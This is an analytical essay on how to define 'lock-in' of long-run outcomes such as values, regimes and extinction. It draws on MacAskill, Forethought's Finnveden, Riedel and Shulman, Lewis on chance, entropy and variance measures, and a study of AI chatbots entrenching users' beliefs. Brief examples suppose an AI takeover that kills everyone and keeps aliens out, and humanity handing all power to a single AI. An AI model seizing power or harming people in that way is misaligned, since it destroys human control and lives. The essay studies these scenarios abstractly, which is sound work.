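Extinction would leave other questions open, such as whether this part of the cosmos will have a lasting civilisation. MacAskill's guesses about other species and aliens imply roughly a 75% chance that someone else would eventually occupy it, provided most other mammals survived. If the chance of a lasting civilisation was 95% while humans were alive, their extinction would make the answer less certain. An AI takeover that killed everyone might instead settle the question, since MacAskill thinks the resulting AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens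 out.

In the report's other example, many independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions, until coordinating the whole of civilisation becomes permanently infeasible. This settles whether a single authority will ever govern everyone, but very little about what the settlers will believe or how they will live, which may get harder to predict as they move apart.

This works only if the settlers are independent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a single institution could spread across the galaxy without losing its values. Each expedition would carry stable values and a fixed procedure for resolving any differences if two branches met again.

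The first settlers might also determine who owns which star systems. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably much easier to defend than to attack, partly because an attacker would have to move resources across light-years and the defender could see them coming. Groups might then keep the star systems they held at the start, whether they had arrived first or bought them at auction. MacAskill says this alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread without any change in ownership. On the uncertainty-reduction definition, we can say that ownership would be locked in but values would not.

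Permanent freedom can also count as lock-in. Many lasting regimes are at least possible today. According to the report, if all of them ever became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised something. For example, a society that had ruled out permanent tyranny would have locked in the absence of tyranny.

### Global value lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might still end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

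Powerful actors can still disagree with each other and change their minds, as long as they stay within the subset. Everyone else can believe anything. But the condition is demanding because it covers *every* powerful actor. Suppose there are a thousand of them, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever adopting values outside the subset. The chance that at least one will do so is 63%. For that chance to be 1%, each actor's chance would have to be about 1 in 100,000. This may be one reason discussions of value lock-in often involve a single ruler or many copies of one mind.

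MacAskill points out that on the general definition, a lock-in event need not involve something coming about and then persisting. The definition of global value lock-in, however, is partly about persistence, because it requires that the powerful already hold values from the smaller subset and are very likely to continue to do so.

Suppose competition among space settlers gradually replaces every ideology with one that favours expansion, and this takes ten thousand years. If the result became predictable when the first ships left, then under the general definition the long-run values of the powerful were locked in at that point. Global value lock-in would come ten thousand years later, when the last powerful group with other values disappeared.

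### The United States or China

MacAskill gives the example of the United States and China competing to become the dominant world power after someone creates aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and does what its makers intend. He expects that even a small lead in developing such AI could quickly become a decisive advantage. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still make a large difference to the long-run future.

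Whether this is lock-in depends on how strongly the winner influences what comes later. Suppose four world orders, W, X, Y and Z, could eventually prevail, and each has a 25% chance before the contest. The table gives their chances after an American victory. After a Chinese victory, W and X have the chances listed for Y and Z, and vice versa.

| Eventual world order | Before the contest | After an American victory, if the winner's influence is strong | After an American victory, if the winner's influence is weak |
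|---|---|---|---|
| W | 25% | 48% | 30% |
| X | 25% | 48% | 30% |
| Y | 25% | 2% | 20% |
| Z | 25% | 2% | 20% |

If the contest strongly influences the outcome, it roughly halves the number of serious possibilities. The world may still go through dozens of constitutions before it reaches W or X, and no constitution in force on the day of victory has to survive. This is MacAskill's main reason for preferring the uncertainty-reduction definition to one based on lasting states.

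With weak influence, all four outcomes remain real possibilities, so it would be hard to call the contest lock-in. It still matters a great deal who wins. If W and X are worth 100 points each and Y and Z are worth 60 (or the other way round), the two victories differ by 8 points in expected value. MacAskill says only that the result would "meaningfully" affect the expected value of the future, which is true whether the winner's influence is weak or strong. His example therefore shows that an event can matter in the long run without creating a lasting state, but to show that the event is lock-in, we must also assume that the winner's influence is strong.

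### Outcomes settled early and outcomes never in doubt

An outcome can be settled before any lasting state exists. In the plague example, it is settled while the survivors are still alive, and in Arthur's contest, it is settled when A has only 55% of the market. The same could happen in politics. MacAskill suggests that if the world committed itself to a few minimal moral norms, they could inexorably lead to much more thorough lock-in later. If so, the outcome would be settled when the world adopted those norms, before anyone had written most of the rules that would eventually bind it.

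Once an outcome is settled, uncertainty about it usually stays low, even if everything else about society changes. A rational observer's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later, or they should change it now. So if an outcome has a 95% probability, there is at most a 10% chance that its probability will ever drop to 50%. If it dropped that far more often, the outcome would fail to happen more than 5% of the time.

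Someone who prefers the persistence definition could say that a society with a settled outcome persists in the set of all conditions that almost certainly lead to that outcome, much as a ball rolling down a hillside is already in the valley where it will stop. This works mathematically, but nobody can tell which conditions belong to the set without first forecasting where each one leads.

A feature can also last without having been locked in at any particular time. Suppose moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to aim at maximising the happiness of all creatures, whatever else happens. A civilisation might adopt this goal in the year 3000 and keep it for a trillion years. Yet the goal would not have been settled at any point in human history, because it was never in doubt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think one could reasonably argue that something like this is probable, or that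 extinction or a Darwinian future is probable.

The moment that settles an outcome may also differ from the event that caused it. In an example from Greaves, helping somebody across the road changes who is born and so leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Even a very well informed observer who saw the help would not change their forecast. The outcome is settled much later, when the takeover becomes likely to succeed and last.

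In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use similar reasoning to decide when a catastrophe happened. They describe a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape, which lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They want to say that the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took over, since after that it was only a matter of time before humanity died out. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

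Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition and the uncertainty-reduction definition can pick out different events. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a regime that takes over and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, which humanity later loses. Suppose the takeover cuts the chance of a good future from 60% to 4%, and a later event cuts it to zero. On their definition, both events are catastrophes, because each destroyed most of the expected value that remained. But the takeover removed nearly all the uncertainty, so the later event locked in very little. They also suggest that the origin of life may have greatly increased the expected value of our planet's future. It was an extremely important event, yet it presumably made the future more uncertain.

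### Finnveden's two statements

In his interview with Future Matters, Finnveden gave the persistence definition instead, and *what is lock in*, a LessWrong post that collects definitions, quotes that one as his. But later in the interview he moved back towards the report's definition, saying that one case counts because the future has become predictable and "many possible paths have been excluded".

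He understandably moved between the two versions, because the report is mostly about cases that satisfy both, in which institutions could have pursued any of many values and then pursue one set for millions of years. Only the interview's version counts features that were inevitable, and only the report's version counts outcomes that are settled but haven't arrived. The table compares the versions on the seven test cases.

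| Case | The interview: very likely to last | The report: a fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A regime nobody can overthrow | Locked in if it is also unlikely to collapse or give up power | Locked in once its survival became likely, if it could have failed |
| A ruler who could change course but won't | Locked in | Locked in once it became clear that he won't, if he might have |
| Endless boom and bust | Locked in if booms and busts count as one state | The loss of other options is locked in when the cycle becomes unavoidable; the phase never is, if the switching is random |
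| The United States or China, once dominant | Locked in if the winner's dominance will last | Locked in if far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely |
| A pleasant, changing utopia | Locked in on a coarse grain, if very likely to stay pleasant | Its pleasantness is locked in if it was once in doubt and no longer is |
| A reflective, open-minded society | Locked in if unlikely to change its mind | Locked in if it could have reached other conclusions |
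| Human extinction | Locked in | Locked in, unless humanity was bound to die out anyway |

The report's version seems more useful to someone deciding what to work on, because trying to change what was always going to happen is pointless. The interview's version is closer to ordinary speech. Most people would call a society locked in to its values if those values were certain to last for a trillion years, without first asking whether things could have gone differently.

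### Tipping points

A definition of tipping points from the study of complex systems closely resembles the uncertainty-reduction definition of lock-in. In *Tipping Points*, Lamberson and Page (2012) define a tipping point as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states. They propose to identify when a system tips by measuring how much the probabilities of its future states change.

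A tipping point can be direct or contextual. In a direct tip, a gradual change in one variable causes a sudden jump in that same variable, as when a few more people join a protest and soon much of the city has joined. In a contextual tip, a gradual change in one variable causes a sudden jump in a different one. For example, a government might slowly replace its soldiers with loyal machines. This could make little difference to a revolution's chance of success for years, until too few soldiers remain to affect the outcome and the chance collapses. Someone watching only for signs of revolution would miss the gradual replacement that caused the collapse.

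Lamberson and Page consider measuring a tip by the reduction in entropy or by divergence. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. Divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, whether or not the new ones are more concentrated.

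The change in entropy and the divergence between the old and new odds can give very different results. Suppose democracy has a 90% chance of prevailing in the long run and dictatorship has 10%, and then a coup reverses the odds. Entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, so uncertainty has not fallen. But the divergence is about 2.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for learning the result of a fair coin toss.

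This is a gap in the uncertainty-reduction definition. The coup may have been the most important event in history, but under that definition it locked nothing in, because the future was equally predictable before and after. Under the persistence definition, the coup would at least change what is locked in, from democracy to dictatorship, if we set the threshold at 90% and the favoured system would last without a break. But it seems odd to call democracy locked in when a coup could still overturn it. One could repair the uncertainty-reduction definition by also counting large changes in what is likely, but that would make it a definition of turning points in general.

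Tipping also differs from lock-in because a system can tip and soon tip back, as when traffic jams and clears by evening, whereas lock-in concerns the long run. And an outcome can be settled without a sudden tip, as in Arthur's contest.

### Lock-in without a sharp moment

Value lock-in might happen very slowly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that there might be no "sharp point" at which it happens, although the eventual values could be highly stable. They imagine a group that is reluctant to fix any particular values, so it first makes society stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years of reflection, its members gradually become more confident about what they want and less likely to ever move far from it.

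Suppose such a society starts with sixteen moral outlooks that are equally likely to prevail, and each century of reflection rules out half of those that remain. After four centuries only one is left. If the narrowing is spread evenly, less than 1% of the possibilities disappear in any year.

It is hard to say when this society was locked in. If "before" and "after" mean the day before and the day after, no date qualifies, since hardly anything changes in a day. If they can extend back to the beginning and forward to the end, year 200 qualifies, but so do years 150 and 250. The simplest solution is to treat lock-in as a process with a start date and an end date. This society then takes four hundred years to lock in its values, while a convention might lock in a language in a week.

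The possibility of slow lock-in affects when people should act more than why they care about lock-in. Eight of the sixteen outlooks are gone by the end of the first century, so someone who wanted to save one of those eight would have to act long before the society seemed close to a decision.

Slow reflection may also settle less than it appears to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in very similar ways, wherever they started. If so, the society would be discovering an outcome that was already settled. Its members would become more certain of that outcome over the centuries, but an observer who knew that all such societies converge would have been certain of it from the start.

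MacAskill expects much faster change, because he thinks AGI would probably drive explosive technological progress. Civilisation would then pass through many of the developments that matter for its long-term path within years or decades. The world might move "quite suddenly" from a wide-open future to one whose course seems clear. Settling the outcome might still take a series of events, but they would come close enough together that historians would probably give them a single name.

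### The rash ruler and the thoughtful society

Two societies each begin with a dozen value systems that could come to govern their future. In one, a ruler seizes power and immediately imposes his favourite. In the other, everyone debates for five hundred years, hears every objection anyone can think of, and agrees on one. Afterwards, each society has a 1% chance of ever changing its values. The number of realistic possibilities has fallen from twelve to one in both, so both count as global value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede this drawback.

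We can see what the definition leaves out by asking where each 1% comes from. In the thoughtful society, there might be a 2% chance that somebody ever finds an important new argument, and a 50% chance that it would persuade people:

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Under the ruler, a new argument would change nothing, and the 1% is the chance that his machinery breaks down. The two societies are equally likely to change, but they would respond very differently if somebody discovered that their values were mistaken.

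In his interview with Future Matters, Finnveden accepted that the definition is "not up to the task of separating good futures from bad ones". He hopes for a future in which everyone has a say and people make serious attempts to compromise, and he would be horrified if a few people imposed their values without much thought. To tell such futures apart, he would prefer finer distinctions between kinds of stability and ways of governing. The report looked at extreme cases because they are unusually easy to analyse. If almost any values could last, many different futures are possible, and it is worth thinking ahead about which we want. He added that the most important decisions may not concern such extreme cases.

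This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that lock-in must be bad, but it answers the example less well, because being open to argument is different from being good. The thoughtful society might have reasoned its way to terrible values, and the ruler might have picked excellent ones by luck. A definition could specify which of them would respond to a new argument without saying which is better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have reason to want this information, since they fear institutions whose values are both badly chosen and "insufficiently flexible".

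## Whose uncertainty counts

Suppose the convention that founds a world government chooses the official language by secret ballot and publishes the result fifty years later. If nobody can reverse the vote, the ballot settles the language, but most people stay uncertain for those fifty years. If we define lock-in as a fall in the public's uncertainty, we would date this lock-in fifty years too late.

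People can also become less uncertain about the future without any event having settled it, as in the society whose long reflection only reveals values it was always going to reach. If psychologists proved next year that almost everyone would agree about what is good after enough thought, the proof would make us much surer of humanity's long-run values without locking them in. People can also be certain of something false, like subjects who believe their ruler's boast that the regime will last a thousand years. So a definition based on uncertainty has to distinguish learning the outcome from settling it.

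### An observer of millions of civilisations

The Forethought report tries to do this with what it calls pseudo-objective probability. This is the probability from a perspective that is much better informed than ours but still treats effectively unpredictable processes, such as the weather and the exact DNA of future humans, as random. The report suggests imagining an observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours and now has to predict what will happen in this one.

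They introduce the idea to explain what they mean by "stable". In his interview with Future Matters, Finnveden applies it to lock-in and calls objective probability "a bit of a fraught concept".

Relying on the observer's forecast lets people be unsure whether something is stable. Suppose two analysts both think a new constitution has a 50% chance of lasting a million years. One thinks the observer would put the chance at either 99% or 1%, and has no idea which. The other is sure the observer would say 50%. The first analyst can say the constitution is "50% likely to be very stable", while the second thinks it definitely isn't very stable.

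The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, published in 1980, explained how these two layers of probability fit together. He called a person's degree of belief their *credence*, and distinguished it from *chance*, which is a fact about the world that people can be wrong about. Somebody who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and who has no information about how it actually landed, should have 50% credence in heads. Somebody who is unsure of the chance should take an average. Lewis imagines a person who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

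0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

In general, if c₁, c₂ and so on are our credences in the different values q₁, q₂ and so on that the chance might have, then

our credence in the outcome = c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + …

Learning more about how things stand changes only the c's, while an event that helps to settle the outcome changes the true chance itself. The ballot changed the true chance, but the opening of the vault fifty years later changed only the c's, as the psychologists' proof would.

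Lewis gives an example of a chance that changes over time. Someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turning by tossing a coin. At first they have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 they have strayed, and the chance is 26%. By 11:45 they have been lucky, and it is 78%. They reach the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. A walker without a map might think until 11:48 that the chance was still about 42%, because they couldn't tell whether their turnings had been good.

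He also shows that chances change in the same way as the credences of an ideal learner who finds out about every event as soon as it happens. This learner already knows the whole past and can learn only when something new happens, so for them learning and settling are the same thing. It therefore makes sense to define lock-in by this imaginary observer's uncertainty, even though our own uncertainty would give the wrong answer.

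### If the future was always determined

Lewis's ideal learner knows every detail of the past, however hard it would be to discover. This is a problem if the world is deterministic, meaning that its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. A learner who knew that state and those laws would give every outcome a probability of zero or one from the start. There would be no uncertainty to reduce, so nothing, not even human extinction, would ever count as lock-in.

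Lewis accepted that a deterministic world has no chances between zero and one. In *Chance and Context*, Handfield and Wilson (2013) quote his answer to how chance can be reconciled with determinism, "it can't be done". They think this is a mistake, since casinos and scientists use such probabilities successfully without first knowing whether the world is deterministic. It would likewise be strange if we had to solve a problem in fundamental physics before we could say whether a dictator's victory had locked anything in.

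Handfield and Wilson propose that the same event has many chances, each relative to a body of evidence. Their example is a simplified game of poker in which nobody can fold or bet, so the order of the deck determines the winner before anyone sees a card. Broadcasters can still show television viewers each player's chance of winning, given the visible cards. Anyone who calculated those chances correctly from the same cards would get the same answer, so they aren't just somebody's opinion.

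The different chances also have to fit together. If F is a more detailed body of evidence than C, then for any outcome A,

chance of A relative to C, given F = chance of A relative to F.

A viewer who is told the order of the deck should therefore replace the broadcaster's figure with the chance based on that order. The more detailed chance takes priority, but only for people who know it.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent chance*, go further and argue that chances at a higher level of description can be objective even if everything is deterministic underneath. A description such as "a democracy with two main parties" fits an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, some of which lead to dictatorship and some of which don't. On their view, both futures really are possible at the level of parties and governments, and don't just seem possible because nobody has looked closely enough.

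Philosophers still disagree about whether determinism rules out such chances. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* lists Karl Popper, Jonathan Schaffer and Lewis among those who hold that it does. The definition of lock-in doesn't depend on which side is right. It needs a forecast that is independent of what people happen to believe, and Handfield and Wilson's relative chances provide one once someone specifies the observer's evidence.

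It is difficult to specify whose uncertainty counts. In the poker game, a viewer who sees only the visible cards may stay uncertain until the dealer turns over the last card, while someone who knows the order of the deck is certain once the dealer has finished shuffling. The result of the secret ballot is likewise fixed but hidden. To say that the vote settled the language, we have to let the observer see inside the vault. But if we let them see everything, they will also see the position of every molecule in the air and, in a deterministic world, work out the weather for the next thousand years.

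The ballots and the molecules are both present facts that determine what happens later. But somebody could open the vault, whereas nobody could measure all the molecules and do the calculation. Handfield and Wilson similarly suggest that the relevant evidence is whatever people *could* know, and admit that what counts as "could" varies with the context. The report's phrase "effectively unpredictable" seems to imply roughly the same standard.

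But technology can move this line. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast much further ahead than people can, and he thinks parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences. If the observer's abilities improved along with ours, a better weather model could reduce the observer's uncertainty about the distant future, and we would have to call its invention a lock-in event. We can therefore choose strict or generous limits for the observer, but they should be the same before and after the event we are asking about.

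### Which civilisations are like ours?

The observer has watched millions of civilisations "similar to ours", and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose 40% of all civilisations that invent AGI end up under a single permanent government. The figure is 60% among those that already had nuclear weapons and 20% among those that were divided between several great powers. We have both nuclear weapons and several great powers, so the figure the observer should use for us depends on which features count towards similarity.

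Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The sample soon runs out if we try to solve it by looking only at civilisations that have both features, and then adding any other features that seem relevant. If half of the remaining civilisations share each new feature with us, only about one in a million is left after twenty features. If "similar" means identical down to the last atom, then in a deterministic world all similar civilisations have the same future, and the uncertainty disappears again.

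So to get the probability, the observer needs a theory of which features of a civilisation matter, as well as a count of civilisations. For example, they need to judge whether nuclear weapons make a world government more likely or only tend to appear alongside something else that does. Two observers who had seen the same civilisations could hold different theories, though a larger sample would rule out more theories.

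Handfield and Wilson think their approach avoids the reference-class problem, because every chance is relative to a specified set-up and no single set-up has to be the right one. This removes the contradiction between the 60% and the 20%, but it doesn't settle which to use when we ask whether something is locked in.

For the most extreme events, the choice of class mainly affects the "before" half of the definition. Once the last human has died, the probability that humans will exist in ten million years is the same under practically every sensible class of civilisations. How likely their extinction was beforehand is much less clear. If nearly all civilisations like ours die out within a million years of inventing agriculture, an observer who puts us in that class would say that the final disaster affected only the date of our extinction.

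### One lock-in with two dates

Two reasonable observers can agree on the reference class and still disagree about when lock-in happened. Suppose two candidates stand for world president in 2100, and the result is so close that it depends on where it rains. One is ruthless and would have a 98% chance of making her rule permanent if elected, while the other would have a 2% chance. The ruthless candidate wins, and in 2120 she signs a decree that makes her regime impossible to remove.

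Both observers treat the rain as random, but only one knows what the candidates are like. The other treats a politician's character as random too, reasoning that it depends on details of the brain that nobody can measure. To the second observer, whoever wins has a 50% chance of becoming a permanent ruler (half of 98% plus half of 2%).

| Time | Chance of a permanent regime, if the observer knows the candidates' characters | Chance of a permanent regime, if the observer treats character as random |
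|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 50% | 50% |
| After the election in 2100 | 98% | 50% |
| After the decree in 2120 | 100% | 100% |

An observer who knows the candidates says that the election locked in the regime, while one who doesn't know them says that the decree did, twenty years later. Comparisons with weather and the DNA of future people don't settle which observer is right, because what a living politician will do is easier to predict than next century's weather but harder to know than what is on a ballot paper.

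The observers don't disagree about any fact, however. If the second one found out the president's character, they would say 98% as well. They also agree that the outcome was open before the election and settled by the end of 2120. That is precise enough for a historian comparing millennia, but less helpful to a campaigner in 2105 who has to decide whether to spend years lobbying the president. Unless the campaigner knows her character, 50% is the sensible figure to start from, and it would be worth a lot of effort to find out what she is like.

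The same ambiguity affects forecasts about lock-in. MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value (a measure of how widely it might differ) to fall by about a third this century. If the variance measures our own uncertainty, part of the fall could come from discoveries, such as how common alien civilisations are. The claim is much more dramatic if it measures the uncertainty of a pseudo-objective observer, because most discoveries of that kind then don't count, and events this century would have to settle about a third of what is now open.

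### Certain on the inside, predictable from outside

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is easiest to see in a model where we know both what the members of a group believe and what an outsider could predict. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) provide such a model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and worry that AI could cause it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn opinions from people and repeat them back. This makes people surer of those opinions, which the next models then learn.

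In the model, one AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. Everyone takes a new measurement in each round, with some random error. The people tell the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and the AI combines their reports and sends everyone the result. Each person then combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, even though its answer already includes what they told it earlier. So they count their own evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again.

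Let N be the number of agents, including the AI. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. When confidence passes from the people to the AI and back again, the loop multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

New measurements keep their influence below the threshold, because each echo is weaker than the last. Above it, the echoes get stronger and the group's confidence grows exponentially until new measurements barely affect it. A group of a hundred people and one AI passes the threshold if both kinds of trust are greater than 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger, so big groups don't automatically pass the threshold.

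They ran the model fifteen times at each of three levels:

| (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | What the group comes to believe | How its confidence changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The truth | Grows steadily |
| 1.0 | Moves towards the truth | Grows faster than the evidence justifies |
| 1.1 | A false value, in every run | Grows exponentially |

The group becomes more and more certain in all three cases. If we measured lock-in by the members' own certainty, we would count all three as lock-in, even the one in which the group was only learning the temperature of the lake.

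An outside observer might know the true temperature but treat the measurement errors as random. At 0.9, this observer can predict from the start what the group will end up believing, so nothing gets settled even though the group learns a great deal. At 1.1, the observer can't at first predict the group's final belief, because it depends on errors that nobody has made yet. Those errors soon settle it, since by the formula a measurement from the hundredth round ends up with less than 1% of the weight of one from the first round. So the outside observer finds lock-in above the threshold and not below it, which seems right.

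The error at 1.1 need not be large, though. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of arriving at exactly the true value, and a group that was wrong by a hundredth of a degree would satisfy that. If the possible final beliefs are all very close together, the observer had little uncertainty to begin with, and what the group has locked in is mostly its overconfidence. (There is also a slip in the theorem as printed, which refers to each agent's average of its own measurements. Those averages would approach the truth in any case. The proof concerns the beliefs people form after hearing from the others.)

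### What happened with language models and real users

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation closer to real conversation, in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an expert who, unknown to the others, got its views by reading theirs. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future young people and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier. The researchers scored each opinion between 0 and 1. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9.

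The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to say that the issue was complex, which left little room for anyone to end up with a moderate view. The simulated people also never encountered new evidence, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show that their beliefs would have survived it.

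Opinions bunching together also doesn't show that the conversations settled anything. One could test this by running the Ginsburg debate a thousand times from the same starting opinions. If it finished near 0.9 every time, the result was probably built into the language model or the instructions. If it finished near 0.9 in half the runs and near 0.1 in the rest, something early in each conversation must have decided it. Researchers can't rerun human history, but they can easily rerun a simulation, which makes it one of the few places where somebody could be the observer of many similar civilisations.

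The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to list the concepts in these conversations, and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. They checked whether the variety of concepts in users' messages began to fall faster when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test.

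The other results were more mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among heavy users, whom the researchers tracked individually, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

Even a clear fall in variety would be weak evidence of lock-in. What people ask a chatbot about is not the same as what they believe, and a year is too short to show that anything is irreversible. Variety also falls when people give up a mistake. A society's variety is also a poor guide to how predictable its future is. If everyone in a country agrees because they all follow the same newspaper, a new editor could change all their minds within a month. A country split evenly between two religions that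 keep all their children and never make converts has much more disagreement, but its future is much more predictable.

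## How much uncertainty is notable, and how much reduction is significant

Once we have chosen an observer, we still have to decide how far their uncertainty must fall before we call something locked in. The Forethought report requires "notable" uncertainty beforehand and a significant reduction afterwards, but it gives no figure for either. MacAskill complains that this draws no clear line between lock-in and other kinds of path dependence. He thinks this definition makes lock-in "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence".

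In the earlier contest between the United States and China, a victory looks like lock-in if it raises the chances of the winner's two favoured world orders from 25% each to 48% each, but not if it raises them only to 30%. No particular figure between 30% and 48% marks where lock-in begins.

One reply is that most useful words are vague. We can recognise a bald man without knowing how many hairs a man has to lose to be bald. Political scientists use a concept similar to lock-in, the "critical juncture". Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a fairly short period in which economic, cultural and other structural influences on politics weaken. The choices open to powerful people then expand "substantially", and their decisions may have "much more momentous" consequences. The definition gives no thresholds for these terms, but scholars have applied the concept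 to everything from welfare policy to the end of the cold war. Capoccia and Kelemen do complain that most of them use it rather casually.

This reply is fine for extreme cases. Human extinction settles a great deal about the long-term future, and a by-election settles almost nothing. But many of the events people argue about fall in between. Two people might expect the same consequences from a treaty on advanced AI and still disagree about whether signing it would be lock-in. They would do better to say how much they expect the treaty to settle.

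Lock-in then becomes a matter of degree, which seems right, but the percentage of uncertainty removed can mislead unless we also know how much there was to begin with. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the world will eventually adopt some particular calendar, and a new law rules it out. The law has removed 100% of the uncertainty about that calendar, but there was hardly any to remove, since a 2% chance has only 0.14 bits of entropy, compared with one bit for an even chance.

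Judging the degree of uncertainty, or of its reduction, also requires a way to measure uncertainty. There are several reasonable measures, and uncertainty can rise on one while falling on another. Height is simpler because, although "tall" is vague, everyone measures height in the same way and so can agree which of two people is taller.

### Three scales

The simplest scale is the count of live possibilities, those above some small probability. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the probability is spread. Variance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. If the possible outcomes are worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and their average value is m, then

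variance = p₁(v₁ − m)² + p₂(v₂ − m)² + …

Suppose the future could be worth 0, 48, 49, 51, 52 or 100 points. The two extremes have a 5% chance each, and the four middling values have a 22.5% chance each. Then people hand all power to a single AI system, and the future's value depends entirely on whether its goals are good. Only 0 and 100 remain possible, each with a 50% chance.

| | Before | After |
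|---|---|---|
| Live possibilities | 6 | 2 |
| Entropy | 2.4 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance | 252 | 2,500 |

The handover settled a lot on the first two scales but made the future about ten times more uncertain on the third. These results all make sense, because there are fewer ways for things to turn out, but an observer who was 90% sure of a future worth about 50 points now has no idea whether it will be wonderful or worthless.

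This problem is more serious than the vagueness MacAskill raises, which we could handle by picking a threshold. No threshold would make these scales give the same result for the handover, because uncertainty rises on some of them and falls on others.

The report's definition is closest to counting live possibilities, so the handover would be lock-in. But counting is flawed too, because ruling out candidates can raise the count. Suppose 200 religions are equally likely to become the world's only religion, so each has a 0.5% chance. If only possibilities with at least a 1% chance count as live, there are none. If a council then rules out 150 of the religions, the remaining 50 have a 2% chance each, and the count rises from zero to 50.

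Entropy needs no threshold. In the example of the world's official language, where the convention leaves English and Mandarin with a 49% chance each, entropy falls from 3.3 bits to 1.2. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as between two or three equally likely languages, which matches the intuitive verdict.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, help explain why there is no single correct scale. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the loss, in some decision, from not knowing the answer. Many measures are valid. Variance is the loss to someone who must guess a number and is penalized by the square of the error. Entropy is the loss to a gambler who must divide a whole fortune among bets on the possible outcomes and who measures success by the number of times the fortune doubles.

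Other decisions give cruder scales. Suppose an investor will leave a country if its chance of becoming a dictatorship is above 50%. News that raises the chance from 49% to 90% is valuable to this investor, but news that raises it from 51% to 90% is useless, because the investor was leaving anyway. This gives "significant" a clear threshold of 50%, but someone making a different decision would need a different threshold.

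For lock-in, the choice between variance and entropy depends on why we are asking. Variance works if we want to know how much is still at stake and can put a number on how good each future would be. Entropy works for features such as the official language, where the options, such as English, Mandarin and Swahili, have no numerical distances between them.

### What an event can be expected to settle

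MacAskill writes about *predictable* path dependence, and predictability matters for reductions in uncertainty too. A single event can increase uncertainty, as the handover did on the variance scale. But a rational observer can never expect a future event to increase their variance or entropy on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who will win an election only by avoiding gaffes until polling day. The same arithmetic applies to a civilisation that has to get through three centuries, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving all three is 12.5% at the start, 25% after one century and 50% after two. Surviving each of the first two centuries therefore makes the final outcome harder to predict, and the third century settles it. But if the civilisation dies in the first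 century, no uncertainty remains. Averaged over survival and extinction, the first century reduces uncertainty.

For variance, we can work out exactly how much. Let V be the value of the future, m the observer's expected value before some event, and M their expected value after it. The difference between V and m has two parts:

V − m = (V − M) + (M − m).

Square both sides and take the average, as judged before the event:

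E[(V − m)²] = E[(V − M)²] + E[(M − m)²] + 2E[(V − M)(M − m)].

The last term is zero. Once the event has happened, M − m is a fixed number, and V − M is zero on average because M is the observer's new average for V. The left-hand side is the original variance, and the first term on the right is the variance that the observer expects to remain. So

original variance − expected remaining variance = variance of M.

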